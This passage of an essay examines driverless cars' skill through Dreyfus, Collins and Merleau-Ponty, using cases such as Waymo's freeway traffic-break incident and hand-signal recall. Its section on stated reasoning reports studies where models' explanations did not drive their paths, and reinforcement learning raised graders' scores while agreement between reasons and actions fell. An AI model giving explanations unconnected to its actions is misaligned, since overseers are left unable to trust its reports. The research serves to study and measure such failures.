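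The skills and the software that coordinates them produced much of this result, so we can't credit all of it to the language model. The model can also output only five kinds of relation, such as an obstacle to pass or an emergency vehicle that needs room. Dreyfus would recognise these as categories that designers have fixed in advance. The model has to put a situation that fits none of them into the nearest one, much as Uber's software had to class a woman pushing a bicycle as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other".

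### A police car weaving across the lanes

A driverless car on a four-lane freeway might come up behind a police car with flashing lights that is weaving slowly from one side of the road to the other. The officer is holding traffic back, perhaps so that a crew can clear debris ahead, and drivers should slow down and stay behind. One of the incidents that led to California's freeway ban involved a Waymo that tried to pass a police car holding back traffic.

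A network trained only on recorded driving may have had just a handful of examples of this manoeuvre, or none. Its training data includes many examples of slow cars moving out of a lane and the drivers behind them speeding up, as well as examples of drivers pulling over for police cars with flashing lights. The network will try to pass the weaving car as soon as its own lane is clear if it treats the situation like a slow car changing lanes, but it may stop on the shoulder unnecessarily if it treats it like a police car signalling drivers to pull over.

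A vision-language-action model can also draw on descriptions of the manoeuvre in drivers' handbooks and news reports. From the images it might produce the sentence "slow down and stay behind the police car because it is holding back all lanes". The path network then has to slow the car gradually behind another vehicle, as cars do in every traffic jam in its training data. A human driver who has never seen a police car do this would probably manage in much the same way, by working out what the police car is doing and then slowing down as usual.

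Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the similar example of a vehicle on fire ahead. The lanes beside it may be clear, so a system that looks only for free space would drive past. Waymo's vision-language model, trained using Gemini, can send a signal that prompts the car to turn round or take another route. In *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, Vanhoucke shows such a model answering a more everyday question about whether parking is allowed in a particular spot at 4 p.m. on a Wednesday. The model answered yes, for up to an hour.

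The police car might take ten seconds to weave across four lanes, but Alpamayo-R1 works from the last two seconds of video, in which the weaving would look like an ordinary lane change. A model needs a longer stretch of video, or some record of its earlier reasoning, to recognise the manoeuvre and apply its general knowledge of what police cars do.

### Time to think

Language models produce their output one token at a time, which takes time that a moving car may not have. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes vision-language models as "too slow for real-time control". Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 milliseconds to produce a path, including 70 to generate about 40 tokens of reasoning. Without the reasoning, it takes 29. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels nearly three metres in 99 milliseconds. If the reasoning were ten times as long, the car would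 travel about 21 metres before it had a new path.

Waymo's system has a fast part and a slow part, so the car doesn't have to wait for the language model before it brakes. The fast part merges camera, lidar and radar data for immediate reactions, while the slow part, a vision-language model, interprets unusual scenes. Both feed into another network that predicts what other road users will do and plans the car's path.

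The slowness of language models is a weaker objection than it seems, because people also reason slowly. A burning vehicle or a weaving police car usually leaves several seconds to think. If a ladder falls off the truck in front, there is no time to reason, but a human driver wouldn't reason about it either.

Waymo's largest models are too big to run in its cars, so it trains smaller ones to reproduce what the large ones do. This works well on average, but a small model may lose some of the large one's knowledge about things that seldom or never came up in this training. The large model's general knowledge was meant to help the car handle such things.

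In August 2026, Waymo gave a police officer's hand signals at a collision scene as its example of what vision-language models help its cars understand. That November, it recalled its software because of how its cars handled officers directing traffic by hand. The language model may have helped in many other cases, and the fault may have been in another part of the software, but having such a model was evidently not enough to prevent the problem.

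### Whether the stated reason determines the path

When a person deliberates, her conclusion affects what she does. A car might instead produce a sensible path and a sensible explanation without either depending on the other. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, warns that in some designs the stated reasoning is a rationalisation of this kind.

EMMA normally produced its rationale before the path, but Hwang and colleagues found no significant difference in quality when they reversed the order. A model that produces its output piece by piece can't base a path on words that come after it. Much of the rationale's benefit must therefore have come from training, where it helped the model learn what to attend to, and not from guiding each decision on the road.

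Nvidia's researchers ran into a related problem. They used reinforcement learning to improve the reasons their model gave for its driving, with another model grading them out of five. The average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5, but the proportion of cases in which the path matched the stated reasons fell from 62% to 53%. When the researchers also rewarded agreement between the path and the reasons, that proportion rose to 85%. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) mentions a later study in which people judged the output of Alpamayo models. Reinforcement learning had often improved the paths while the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

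Agreement between a model's stated reasons and its path doesn't prove that the reasons affect the path, since both may be responses to the same red light. To find out, researchers have to change the words while leaving the images alone. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in a driving simulator in *VLADriveBench*. ORION, another vision-language-action model, usually acted in agreement with its stated reasons. But when they took a passage that made it slow down and shuffled the words into nonsense, it slowed down just as much. Repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect of the original passage. ORION's text therefore influences its path, but not through the text's meaning.

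Alpamayo 1.5, a successor to Alpamayo-R1, behaved quite differently. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted reasoning about a car ahead while the road was empty, it travelled 20 metres less than usual in about six seconds. They also put real obstacles in its way and inserted the claim that the road was clear. It hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, though it had stopped every time when it used its own reasoning. The false claim made no difference when the obstacle was a stopped car in the lane.

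*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on recordings of real roads and found a weaker link between reasoning and driving. Changing the decision in Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning moved its path an average of 0.64 metres more than rephrasing it did. This was the largest effect of any rewriting in any of the models, and it was 19% of the effect of blanking out the cameras. That is a demanding comparison, because nobody would expect a driver's thoughts to matter as much as being able to see. The end of the path moved by about two metres, which is enough to put a car in the next lane.

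Another of their results is harder to explain away. In 155 scenes, Alpamayo 1.5 produced text describing a planned move to the left or right, but its path ended on the described side in only 71, about as often as expected by chance. The measure is crude, since a small nudge to the left on a road that bends right would count as a mismatch. But the path of another model, AutoVLA, ended on the described side in 187 of 202 scenes in one set of recordings, so the measure can detect agreement where it exists.

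The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Nguyen and colleagues mostly tested whether words make the car slow down or speed up, while the coin-toss result concerns whether it goes left or right. Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning may well affect whether the car stops but have little effect on which way it steers. The simulator also looked unlike the real roads on which Nvidia had trained the model, so the images probably influenced the model less and the words more. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the effects they measured as upper limits.

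In familiar driving, a loose connection between the car's reasoning and its path wouldn't trouble Dreyfus, because he thought that experts who explain what they did often cite rules they no longer use. The connection matters much more in an unfamiliar situation, since reasoning that leaves the path unchanged isn't deliberation about what to do. But if the reasoning does change the path, mistakes in the reasoning will change it too. Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, pointed out in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the largest AI models still hallucinate, or produce confident falsehoods.

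Waymo has a separate system that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. This should stop a car whose language model has overlooked a pedestrian. It is less likely to help with the weaving police car, because a path through an empty lane may pass every check and still be wrong.

### Whether this is knowing-that again

Dreyfus could object that this brings back what he criticised. "The police car is holding back all lanes" states a fact, and a model that derives a path from it seems to do what a novice driver does with a speedometer reading. On his view, someone can know any number of such facts without knowing how to drive.

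A sentence such as "slow down and stay behind" doesn't specify how hard to brake or how much room to leave. The path network determines both using what it learned from recorded driving, so the language model doesn't need to look up further sentences. The objection would be strong if the sentence alone had to determine how the car drives. The car relies on facts mainly in unfamiliar situations, where the Dreyfus brothers themselves thought human experts reason from facts.

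The objection is also wrong about what a language model has learned. Minsky hoped to give computers common sense by cataloguing facts, but a language model has no such catalogue to search. Training has adjusted its weights so that, given a text or an image, it produces a suitable continuation, and what is suitable depends on the whole input. Shown a police car weaving across a freeway, it may produce the one relevant fact about police cars without first going through the others. This is fairly close to how Dreyfus described the experienced teacher in her classroom.

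A more difficult version of the objection is that a model can't learn the background people share from text, because writers leave out what every reader already knows. But writers also rely on that background constantly. Suppose a story includes the lines, "A ball rolled into the street. She braked hard, but nobody came." The second sentence makes little sense unless the reader knows that children run after balls, which the writer doesn't mention. A network that learns to predict how such stories continue has to pick up much of what their writers took for granted. This is probably why language models easily handle the children's stories that programs couldn't handle around 1970.

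Vision-language models may still lack some of the background. Waymo reports that they lack spatial awareness on their own. People write that floods carry cars away, but they seldom describe how a foot of moving water looks from behind a windscreen. A model could learn about the danger from text without learning how such water looks. One would expect roughly this gap if the Dreyfus brothers were right about children and water.

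Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, tested something close to the relevance problem. They sorted the things visible in recorded street scenes into three groups. In one scene, a car drives through a green light while a pedestrian stands by the crosswalk and another car is parked on the shoulder. The light affects what the moving car is doing, the pedestrian would affect it if he stepped out, and the parked car doesn't matter. The researchers wrote 7,285 questions about such differences and put them to 13 models, ten of them built for driving.

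The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with about 46% for guessing. This is some evidence of a sense of relevance, but not one reliable enough to trust with driving. All the models were fairly small, and larger ones would probably do better. Chembu and colleagues used a much larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, to draft the classifications behind the questions, and human reviewers had to correct 46% of its drafts. Its most common mistake was to treat something irrelevant as a cause of what the car was doing. Newer models have since surpassed Opus 4.6.

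A general model scored best, and training for driving usually lowered scores. Alpamayo 1.5 scored 34 percentage points below the general model it is built on. Part of this drop may come from trouble with the question format, since unreadable answers counted as wrong and the model scored worse than guessing would. But another driving model scored only two points below its own general model. Chembu and colleagues attribute the difference to what the developers rewarded. The losses were smallest where developers had rewarded correct answers separately from good paths, so a car doesn't have to lose its general knowledge when it learns to drive.

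The 13 models' scores on the questions also barely correlated with how closely their paths matched those of human drivers. So a model may have picked up much of the background from human writing without using it to drive. It could correctly explain why nobody should drive into floodwater and still plan a path through it.

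## Traffic as a social practice

A red light, unlike a flood, affects traffic only because drivers treat it as a reason to stop. The same is true of a queue, whose turn it is at a junction, or an officer's raised hand. Dreyfus's notion of the background includes familiarity with people and their practices, yet most of his driving examples involve one person dealing with gears, bends and off-ramps. *The Social Nature of Skills* objects that his model of skill covers only operational norms and neglects social ones. Braking hard enough for a wet bend would meet an operational norm, and letting another driver go first would meet a social one. The objection is a little unfair, since the advanced beginner in his model learns to tell impatient drivers from drunk ones, but the model does emphasise operational norms over social ones.

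### Collins's reply to Dreyfus

In *The New Orthodoxy*, a 2008 reply to Dreyfus, the sociologist Harry Collins accepted that rules for applying rules lead to a regress, but thought Dreyfus had looked for the solution in the wrong place. Dreyfus had used Freeman's work on rabbits to show how a brain could respond to what matters, and Collins was suspicious of how easily rabbits fitted Dreyfus's account. If skill consists of an individual body coping with its surroundings, then people and rabbits have much the same kind of skill. Collins could imagine engineers building an artificial rabbit one day, but could not see how they would build an artificial member of a society. He thought a machine's lack of a society mattered far more than its lack of a body.

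Collins's main example is riding a bicycle. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had used it to illustrate tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words. Collins argued that bicycle riding mixes two kinds of tacit knowledge.

Balancing on a bicycle is a bodily skill. Dreyfus pointed out that a cyclist who starts observing how she stays upright risks falling over. Collins agreed, but put this down to the limits of human brains and bodies, which he called somatic limits. On an asteroid with very weak gravity, a bicycle would topple so slowly that the rider could balance by following written instructions. Engineers have built machines that balance a bicycle using gyroscopes and feedback. So we can't judge whether a machine can balance a bicycle from the fact that people do it without thinking.

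Riding in traffic also takes what Collins called collective tacit knowledge. The rider has to understand the local conventions, and those in China require different behaviour from those in America. Collins wrote that, as far as anyone knew, people could acquire this knowledge only through socialisation, by growing up in a society or becoming part of it. The knowledge is collective because no individual decides the conventions. Someone can try out a new word or mannerism, but everyone else determines whether it catches on.

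Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch had earlier drawn a related distinction between two kinds of action. A machine can copy some actions just by repeating the movements, as in keying a known telephone number. Others need different movements on different occasions. If someone greets a friend in exactly the same way every time, it soon stops being a greeting and starts to seem odd. The same movement can also serve for different actions. A signature may pay a bill or surrender a country, and a driver who flashes the headlights may mean "after you" or "get out of my way".

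Applied to driverless cars, his argument goes roughly like this:

1. In traffic, the right thing to do depends on what other people are doing and how they will take one's own movements.
2. That depends on conventions that differ between societies and keep changing.
3. Only someone socialised into a society can grasp its conventions.
4. There is no foreseeable way to socialise a machine.

In Collins's view, no foreseeable machine can drive in traffic as people do. He was asking whether a machine could mimic human actions by any means, so he can't defend his claim by saying that a successful car drives differently from a person. This makes his claim easier to test than most of Dreyfus's.

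### Automated cars among other road users

Barry Brown has studied self-driving cars for years by looking closely at videos. *The Trouble with Autopilots* (2017), an early study he wrote with Eric Laurier, uses public videos of Tesla's Autopilot and Google's self-driving car to examine how drivers communicate through their cars' movements and interpret the movements of others. *Designing Motion* (Brown, Laurier and Vinkhuyzen, 2022) uses video from India, Spain, France, Chile and the United States to study how people coordinate in traffic without relying only on formal rules. For example, a driver who creeps forward at a junction shows that she means to go.

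In *The Halting Problem* (2023), Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos filmed by enthusiasts trying out self-driving cars. They examined the sequences in detail instead of counting types of event. The cars had particular trouble with yielding, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023).

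In one of the videos, a family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street with no crossing. A self-driving car approaches and slows down, and the two adults wave it on. It stops beside them anyway and stays there for 11 seconds. The family starts to cross, the car starts to move, and they jump back onto the pavement. The person in the back seat winds down the window and shouts, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

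The car made two mistakes. It didn't respond to the wave, and it moved off after it had in effect told people who wanted to cross to go ahead, by stopping next to them and waiting. It is unclear why it moved off, but the software may have taken the pedestrians' standing still for 11 seconds as evidence that they weren't going to cross. They were standing still because they were trying to work out what the car was doing, so a prediction that ignores the car's effect on them will go wrong.

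Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) describes later fieldwork by Brown and his colleague Hannah Pelikan. Pelikan rode self-driving shuttle buses over a long period and filmed them from several angles. Brown filmed self-driving cars in the United States, where many junctions are four-way stops. Drivers there are supposed to go in the order they arrive, but when they arrive at nearly the same time, they watch for small movements to settle who goes first. Brown found that the self-driving cars stop and wait a very long time before going. Sometimes they start at the same moment as another car, and then both stop again. The other driver can't tell whether the self-driving car is going.

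A simple calculation shows how slowness could cause this. Suppose a human driver waits between two and four seconds before deciding that the automated car isn't going, with every moment in that range equally likely. Suppose also that each side needs half a second to notice the other has moved. If the automated car sets off after three seconds, both cars will set off if she goes between 2.5 and 3.5 seconds, which happens half the time. If it sets off after one second, she always sees it go and waits. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that a car can cause confusion by waiting too long, even if it correctly identifies whose turn it is.

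Brown's group call the cars' habit of stopping when unsure the "halting problem". *Driverless cars stopping dead seems to be a default setting*, in The Conversation, gives their view that stopping in the road can cause bigger problems than it avoids. Pelikan says that human interaction has no "time-out mode". Other people still have to interpret what a stopped car is doing.

These studies show clearly how encounters go wrong but can't show how often. People who post videos of self-driving cars probably choose the interesting moments, and the researchers looked for failures. The 2023 footage is also old for this technology. The newer fieldwork suggests that hesitant yielding persisted, but without counts we can't tell whether it had become rarer.

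In *Breaking Ground*, Mlynář, Nanchen and Ehrenzeller studied an automated delivery van in Switzerland from the developers' side. They filmed the start-up LOXO at work in June and October 2024. In October, three weeks after trials began in Bern, they rode along on two round trips to a parcel hub about two kilometres from the depot. One of the company's founders stayed on the phone to a developer in Fribourg throughout both trips, more than 40 minutes. On one trip the developer tried driving the van remotely. On the other, a colleague collected data for software that would choose a speed from moment to moment, replacing a system based on fixed rules.

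They concluded that driving is a social phenomenon rather than an individual one, and quoted a description of traffic as "a travelling company" whose members provide for each other's safe passage. The idea fits the four-way stop well. But they mostly observed how much the developers had to coordinate with each other to run one van, which is weaker evidence about how people in the street understood the van.

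### The traffic break on Interstate 280

In California, police hold back freeway traffic with a weaving manoeuvre called a traffic break. In early November 2026, a driverless Waymo tried to pass one on Interstate 280, near San Francisco, while highway patrol officers were making room for someone to clear debris. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* dates the incident to November 6, while KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) places it in the following week.

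Accounts of what the car did also differ. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, describes the car trying to speed past two patrol cars in the fast lane, then steering around one that swerved. Potter writes that the car edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated, and that an officer swerved into the gap. Rivers adds that it was briefly on the shoulder. All three agree that officers had to block the car with their own, and that it stayed behind them afterwards. The highway patrol told reporters that it had not been in contact with Waymo before or after the incident.

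To respond properly, a driver has to understand who is weaving, why, and when the weaving will end. If an ordinary car weaved like this, she might suspect that its driver was drunk and try to keep well away. Because it is a patrol car, the same movement is an order. The order applies to everyone, so if the lane beside the patrol car is empty, the other drivers are staying out of it deliberately, and she should too. The order lasts until the officers speed up or pull over, even if the road ahead looks clear long before that.

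In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls meeting his first traffic break soon after he moved to California. He didn't know what it was, but he saw police swerving in front of him with their lights on, so he slowed down and stayed behind them, reasoning that they probably didn't want him to pass.

This story is a problem for Collins as well as for Waymo. Hogan had not been socialised into this custom, yet he understood it correctly the first time. He must have relied on something more general, such as knowing that when the police do something strange in front of other drivers, it is usually meant for those drivers. Collins could rightly reply that Hogan learned this by growing up among people, but a language model can learn such general knowledge from text, without having belonged to any community.

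The incident may have been partly a failure of perception. Barmann wonders whether a Waymo recognises the police when their lights aren't flashing. If the software mistook the patrol cars for ordinary traffic, trying to pass them was reasonable given that mistake. The car eventually dropped back, but it would have done the same if a delivery van had closed the gap, so this doesn't show whether it recognised the police. A human driver would see that the patrol car had swerved at her because she had tried to pass, and would probably be embarrassed.

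### An officer hidden from view

The recall Waymo filed in November 2026 over hand signals concerned a narrower mistake. The cars might stop for an officer directing traffic and then enter the junction without permission. According to 界面新闻's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a Chinese summary of the regulator's notice, the fault affected software from before a September 17 update. Claims Journal reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions but something then temporarily hid the officer. Waymo completed the update on November 6, before filing the recall.

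In these cases the cars had done much of what Collins would have thought impossible. They had identified a person with authority over the junction and recognised the gesture well enough to stop. They seem to have misjudged how long the order lasted. An officer may hold up her hand for only two seconds, but drivers have to wait until she waves them on or stops directing traffic, even if a bus passes between her and them.

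An engineer could call this a memory fault. At Tempe and in the Cruise crash, software also lost or ignored information about a person that it had had a moment earlier. The software might keep an order in force for some time after the officer disappears from view, but someone would have to decide how long. Ten seconds would be too short if a long truck stuck in the junction was hiding the officer, and too long if she had driven away. A human driver doesn't need a time limit because she has some idea why the officer is there, so she goes on waiting if the fire engine is still in the road.

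Hogan raises a harder case, in which the person directing traffic isn't a police officer and waves the car through a red light. Most people will stop for a passer-by who holds up both hands at a crash, even if they don't know whether the law requires it. They would be much more reluctant to follow him through a red light, because a mistake there would be much more dangerous. A list of people entitled to direct traffic wouldn't capture this difference, but a model that takes in the whole scene might.

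The recall shows that the cars couldn't reliably tell when an officer's order had ended. We can't tell how unreliable they were, because the recall doesn't show how often they obeyed officers correctly. The reports mention only one collision.

### Learning norms from recorded traffic

Premise 3 of the argument, that only socialisation gives a grasp of conventions, now looks doubtful in general. In 2008 Collins proposed a test for it in which an editor corrects passages such as "My spell-checker will correct weerd processor but won't correct world processor". A good editor leaves both errors alone because the writer made them on purpose. Collins thought a machine could match human editors on well-chosen passages only if it were embedded in society. Language models now edit sentences like this without difficulty, and they learned to do so mainly from text.

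Collins anticipated part of the answer when he noted that even a very elaborate table of stored responses would fail in a changing world unless people kept updating it. A trained network likewise doesn't pick up new customs until someone retrains it on new examples, and in that sense it depends on members of society. This dependence makes its grasp of conventions second-hand and liable to go out of date, but Collins claimed much more than that.

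Recordings of traffic also capture a lot of convention. *Developing Socially Acceptable Autonomous Vehicles*, by social scientists who worked with car engineers, describes a man waiting in a group at a crossing in San Francisco. When another man crosses before the light changes, the first man follows. The engineers wanted diagrams of a pedestrian's possible states and what moves him between them, but the social scientists felt that such diagrams lost something essential. They were probably right about the diagrams, but a network that learns to predict pedestrians from recordings doesn't need one and could easily learn that people follow each other into the road.

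Waymo's cars have become more like the drivers around them. They were known for excessive caution, but *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports them making illegal U-turns in San Francisco and accelerating hard as soon as a light turns green. Whether this change came from training or from engineers' adjustments, it shows that a car can take on local habits without growing up among the people who have them.

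The illegal U-turns also point to a gap in learning by imitation. A habit can be common without other people accepting it. Suppose that on some street six in ten drivers go slightly over the speed limit, and six in ten stop on the crosswalk when traffic backs up. Most people put up with the speeding but resent the blocked crosswalk. A network that learns by matching recorded paths will treat the two habits alike because they are equally common. A new driver learns the difference from other people's reactions, such as a horn, a glare or a remark from a passenger.

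Developers could also use such reactions to train the network to avoid moves that make other drivers brake or sound their horns. Collins would object that reward and punishment don't amount to socialisation, since a child brought up on nothing else wouldn't become a social adult. This is plausible, although he offers it only as his understanding. But developers can combine rewards with recordings of how people drive and with a language model trained on people's arguments about who was in the wrong.

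Recordings of human drivers don't show how people respond to a car with nobody at the wheel. When a human driver pauses at a crossing, pedestrians can see her face and her nod. The same pause means something different if the driver's seat is empty. Learning how others interpret a driverless car's movements requires putting the car in traffic, so Collins has a point about participation. But Waymo's cars take part in traffic all day, and engineers can use what the sensors record, so participation may be both necessary and possible for a machine.

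Being held to account is more difficult. Mlynář and colleagues call a vehicle accountable if people can see its actions as reasonable by common sense and established norms. A car can meet this standard without knowing that the standard exists. But people usually also respond when others object to what they did. A driver who is honked at for blocking someone's way may raise a hand to apologise, and is more careful next time. In the video of the family at the kerb, the person in the back seat apologised, but an empty car would have had nobody to do so.

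People then have to complain to the company, and the corrections come as traffic citations, recalls and orders from regulators. Hogan jokes that the cars will become upstanding citizens "recall by recall". This works for serious or widely shared incidents, but nobody reports a car to a regulator for waiting slightly too long at a four-way stop. A human driver gets corrected for small mistakes like this several times a week, while a fleet gets corrected only if somebody decides to look for them in the recordings.

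### Customs that differ from place to place

Smaller versions of Collins's contrast between China and America exist within one country. IEEE Spectrum's *The Big Problem With Self-Driving Cars Is People* says that drivers and pedestrians around Boston usually acknowledge each other briefly. If a driver doesn't do this, the pedestrian assumes the driver hasn't seen them. In parts of New York City, drivers and pedestrians may deliberately avoid eye contact to force each other to yield. The article infers that a car that can drive in one of these places may be poorly equipped for the other.

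Local variation in traffic customs is no great obstacle by itself, provided that there are enough recordings from each place. Suppose that a pedestrian who looks away from an approaching car then steps out 20% of the time in one city and 60% of the time in another. A network trained on equal numbers of such cases from both cities, with no indication of where each came from, would predict about 40%, which is wrong in both. But the car's location is always available, and a network that gets it as an input, or can recognise the city from its streets, can learn both customs.

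A better measure of a car's skill is how much local driving it needs before it copes in a new place. A person who moves from Boston to New York builds on what she already knows. She expects the customs to differ, notices that people are avoiding her eyes, and adjusts within weeks. Waymo's expansion is a weak test of whether a car can do the same, because American cities share most of their traffic law and many of their driving habits. Baidu offers a better test, because its cars learned to drive in China and now carry passengers without a driver in Abu Dhabi, which is already more than Collins foresaw. Baidu's London trials should be harder still, since drivers there keep to the left and often rely on informal give and take in narrow streets. Those trials don't yet show much, because the cars still have safety staff on board.

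### Who adapts to whom

Drivers and pedestrians also learn how automated cars behave, so the cars may not need to master every existing custom. Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024) studied robots in public streets and found that the robots are in effect "granted passage" by passers-by, who make room for them. A robot gets through because of their practical work as much as its own.

In a later paper on delivery robots in Britain, the same researchers call the street as people know it and the robot's technical version of it "incommensurate" (Reeves, Pelikan and Cantarutti 2025). If that were strictly true, it would be surprising that robots get down the street at all. The earlier study suggests that they manage because people compensate for the mismatch. But a trained car that predicts pedestrians well must represent at least some of what the pedestrians are responding to, so the two versions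 probably overlap more than "incommensurate" implies.

Accommodation complicates the evidence about skill, because if drivers have learned to leave extra room around a Waymo, part of its good record is due to them. But human drivers also depend on others to allow for their mistakes, so this would count against the cars only if they received much more help than they gave. A standoff in San Francisco in December 2025 shows what can happen when nobody is there to help. InsideEVs' *‘Causing “Waymo” Problems Than Necessary!’* describes three Waymos stuck on a steep, narrow street. Two had touched, and the third faced the other way. None of them sounded a horn, signalled or backed up. Stopping after a contact may well have been correct, given what happened when a Cruise car moved off after one. But three human drivers would normally have waved at each other until one of them reversed.

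When self-driving cars adapt to other road users, it is unclear whom they should please. In *Calibrating Autonomous Vehicles' Prosociality in Interaction with Human Road Users*, Hauber, Preis and Engeln studied when, and towards whom, automated cars should yield and signal, and noted how little evidence from real streets there was. They carried out 13 observations in San Francisco, 11 from inside the cars, and 28 interviews with people including pedestrians and cyclists. A car that yields to everyone may please pedestrians but anger the drivers behind it. Human drivers strike this balance without thinking, but a company has to choose for its fleet, and its choice then applies to thousands of cars at once.

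People and cars could settle on new conventions. Pedestrians might learn that a robotaxi will always wait for them, and robotaxis might learn to show clearly when they are about to move. The cars would then be following customs that had developed partly in response to them, and it would no longer matter much that they had never learned some of the old ones. Collins's demand that a machine be socialised into an existing society would seem too strict, because the society would have partly adapted to the machine.

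This reply works best for ordinary traffic, where the same kind of encounter happens thousands of times a day and both sides get plenty of practice. It helps much less with traffic breaks, which few drivers see often and which keep officers too busy to learn how a particular company's software behaves. The officers on Interstate 280 did adapt, by using their patrol cars to block one robotaxi while they were trying to hold back all the other traffic.

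## Whether understanding the road requires a body

Dreyfus gave the body a much larger role than Collins did. He took most of his account of the body from Merleau-Ponty, who used a driver as one of his examples.

### The driver who sees that he can pass

In *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945), Merleau-Ponty describes an experienced driver who enters a lane and sees that "I can pass" without comparing the lane's width with the car's. People likewise go through doorways without measuring them against their shoulders. A woman keeps the feather in her hat clear of anything that might break it because she senses where the feather is. A blind man feels the pavement at the tip of his cane, not the pressure of the handle on his palm. Merleau-Ponty thought that these people had stopped treating the car, the hat or the cane as an object with a certain size and had made it part of the body with which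 they move and perceive. The body schema, his term for a person's practical sense of where her body is and what it can do, extends to the corners of the car as she learns to drive.

He denied that a habit like this is either knowledge of facts or a set of reflexes. A good typist may be unable to say where the letters are on the keyboard. An experienced organist can be ready to perform on an unfamiliar organ, with more or fewer keyboards and the stops in different places, after an hour's practice. An hour seems too short to replace one set of reflexes with another, and the organist doesn't behave like someone memorising a plan. Drivers adjust in a similar way when they hire a van. Every gap is tighter than they are used to, but most of them soon adapt.

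The driver's brain may be making a comparison that he doesn't notice. Still, experiments support the idea that people perceive openings in relation to their own bodies. *Reversible Dynamics, Asymmetric Actions* (Shavit, 2026) cites 1987 work by Warren and Whang showing that how people walk through an opening depends on its width relative to their bodies, not on its width alone. By the same measure, a 2.4-metre gap is a third wider than a car 1.8 metres wide, but only a seventh wider than a van 2.1 metres wide.

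People also seem to judge gaps in traffic by what they can do. *Drivers' decision-making when attempting to cross an intersection* describes an experiment in which adults crossing a road on foot accepted smaller gaps than children did. The proposed explanation was that children keep a steady speed less consistently when walking through a gap. This is weaker evidence, since children may also wait for larger gaps because adults tell them to be careful near roads.

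### Intentional arc and maximal grip

Dreyfus took the term "intentional arc" from Merleau-Ponty. It refers to the loop by which a person's experience changes how the world looks to her, which in turn changes how she acts. In Dreyfus's example, people who learn their way around a city come to see its streets differently, so they don't need to consult a description stored in their heads. A driver who has skidded on wet leaves may likewise see the next patch as slippery without recalling the skid.

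Maximal grip is the tendency to move towards the best available hold on a situation, in both perceiving and acting. In *The Current Relevance of Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of Embodiment* (1996), Dreyfus quotes Merleau-Ponty's observation that each picture in a gallery has a best viewing distance. Visitors tend to find that distance without thinking. A driver does much the same when she edges forward past a hedge to see down a side road. On Dreyfus's account, she feels a tension when her position isn't right and moves to relieve it, without needing to know beforehand what the right position is.

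In the same paper, Dreyfus distinguished three ways the body affects what people perceive. Chairs look suitable for sitting on partly because human bodies get tired and bend at the knee, partly because people have learned to sit, and partly because they grew up in a culture where people sit on chairs, unlike that of traditional Japan. The cultural part overlaps with Collins's concerns, so the argument from the body depends mainly on the body's shape and basic skills.

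### The field of safe travel

A few years before Merleau-Ponty's book, the American researchers Gibson and Crooks (1938) described driving in similar terms in *A theoretical field-analysis of automobile driving*. They held that a driver perceives a "field of safe travel", defined as "the field of possible paths which the car may take unimpeded". The field shrinks when a truck pulls out ahead, and it also depends on how sharply the car can turn at its current speed. The idea later developed into the concept of affordances, the opportunities for action that surroundings offer to a particular person or animal.

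Gibson and Crooks compared the depth of the field with the shortest distance in which the car can stop. Suppose a driver travelling at 40 miles an hour takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at seven metres per second squared. She covers about 27 metres before braking and 23 metres while braking, or 50 metres in all. If the road ahead is clear for 100 metres, the ratio is 2. Software that reacted in 0.3 seconds would stop the same car in about 28 metres, raising the ratio to about 3.5.

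Gibson and Crooks thought drivers kept this ratio constant, and inferred that better brakes would not make driving safer. If new brakes let a driver stop in 40 metres instead of 50, she would soon accept 80 metres of clear road instead of 100. A driverless car doesn't have this habit unless its developers give it one, though a network that imitates human drivers might copy following distances that the car doesn't need.

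According to Shavit, Gibson and Crooks held that the field exists objectively, whether or not the driver is aware of it, and that skill consists partly in perceiving it accurately. If so, someone can calculate the field from outside. *The Field of Safe Motion*, a paper by Johnson, Engström and Victor published by Waymo, does this with reachability analysis, which works out where each road user could get to in a given time. The model uses a driver's physical capabilities and what other people might foreseeably do to determine whether the driver still has a way to avoid a collision. It is a tool for assessing driving, so it isn't evidence that any car perceives the road this way.

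### Whose body sets the limits

The argument that a driverless car lacks the necessary body goes as follows:

1. What a driver perceives as passable, near or dangerous depends on having a body of a certain kind.
2. The computer in a driverless car has no such body.
3. So it can't perceive the road as people do.

The argument depends on what kind of body premise 1 refers to. In Merleau-Ponty's example, the body that has to fit through the gap is the car's. A tall driver and a short one can take the same car through the same gaps, but neither could take a van through all of them.

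Shavit shows how much depends on the details of the vehicle. The tightest circle that the middle of a car's rear axle can follow has the radius

R = L / tan δ

where L is the distance between the front and rear axles and δ is the largest angle to which the front wheels turn. If δ is 35 degrees, R is about 3.7 metres for a car with L = 2.6 metres and 4.3 metres for one with L = 3 metres. Two cars with the same outer dimensions can therefore differ in which parking spaces they can easily enter.

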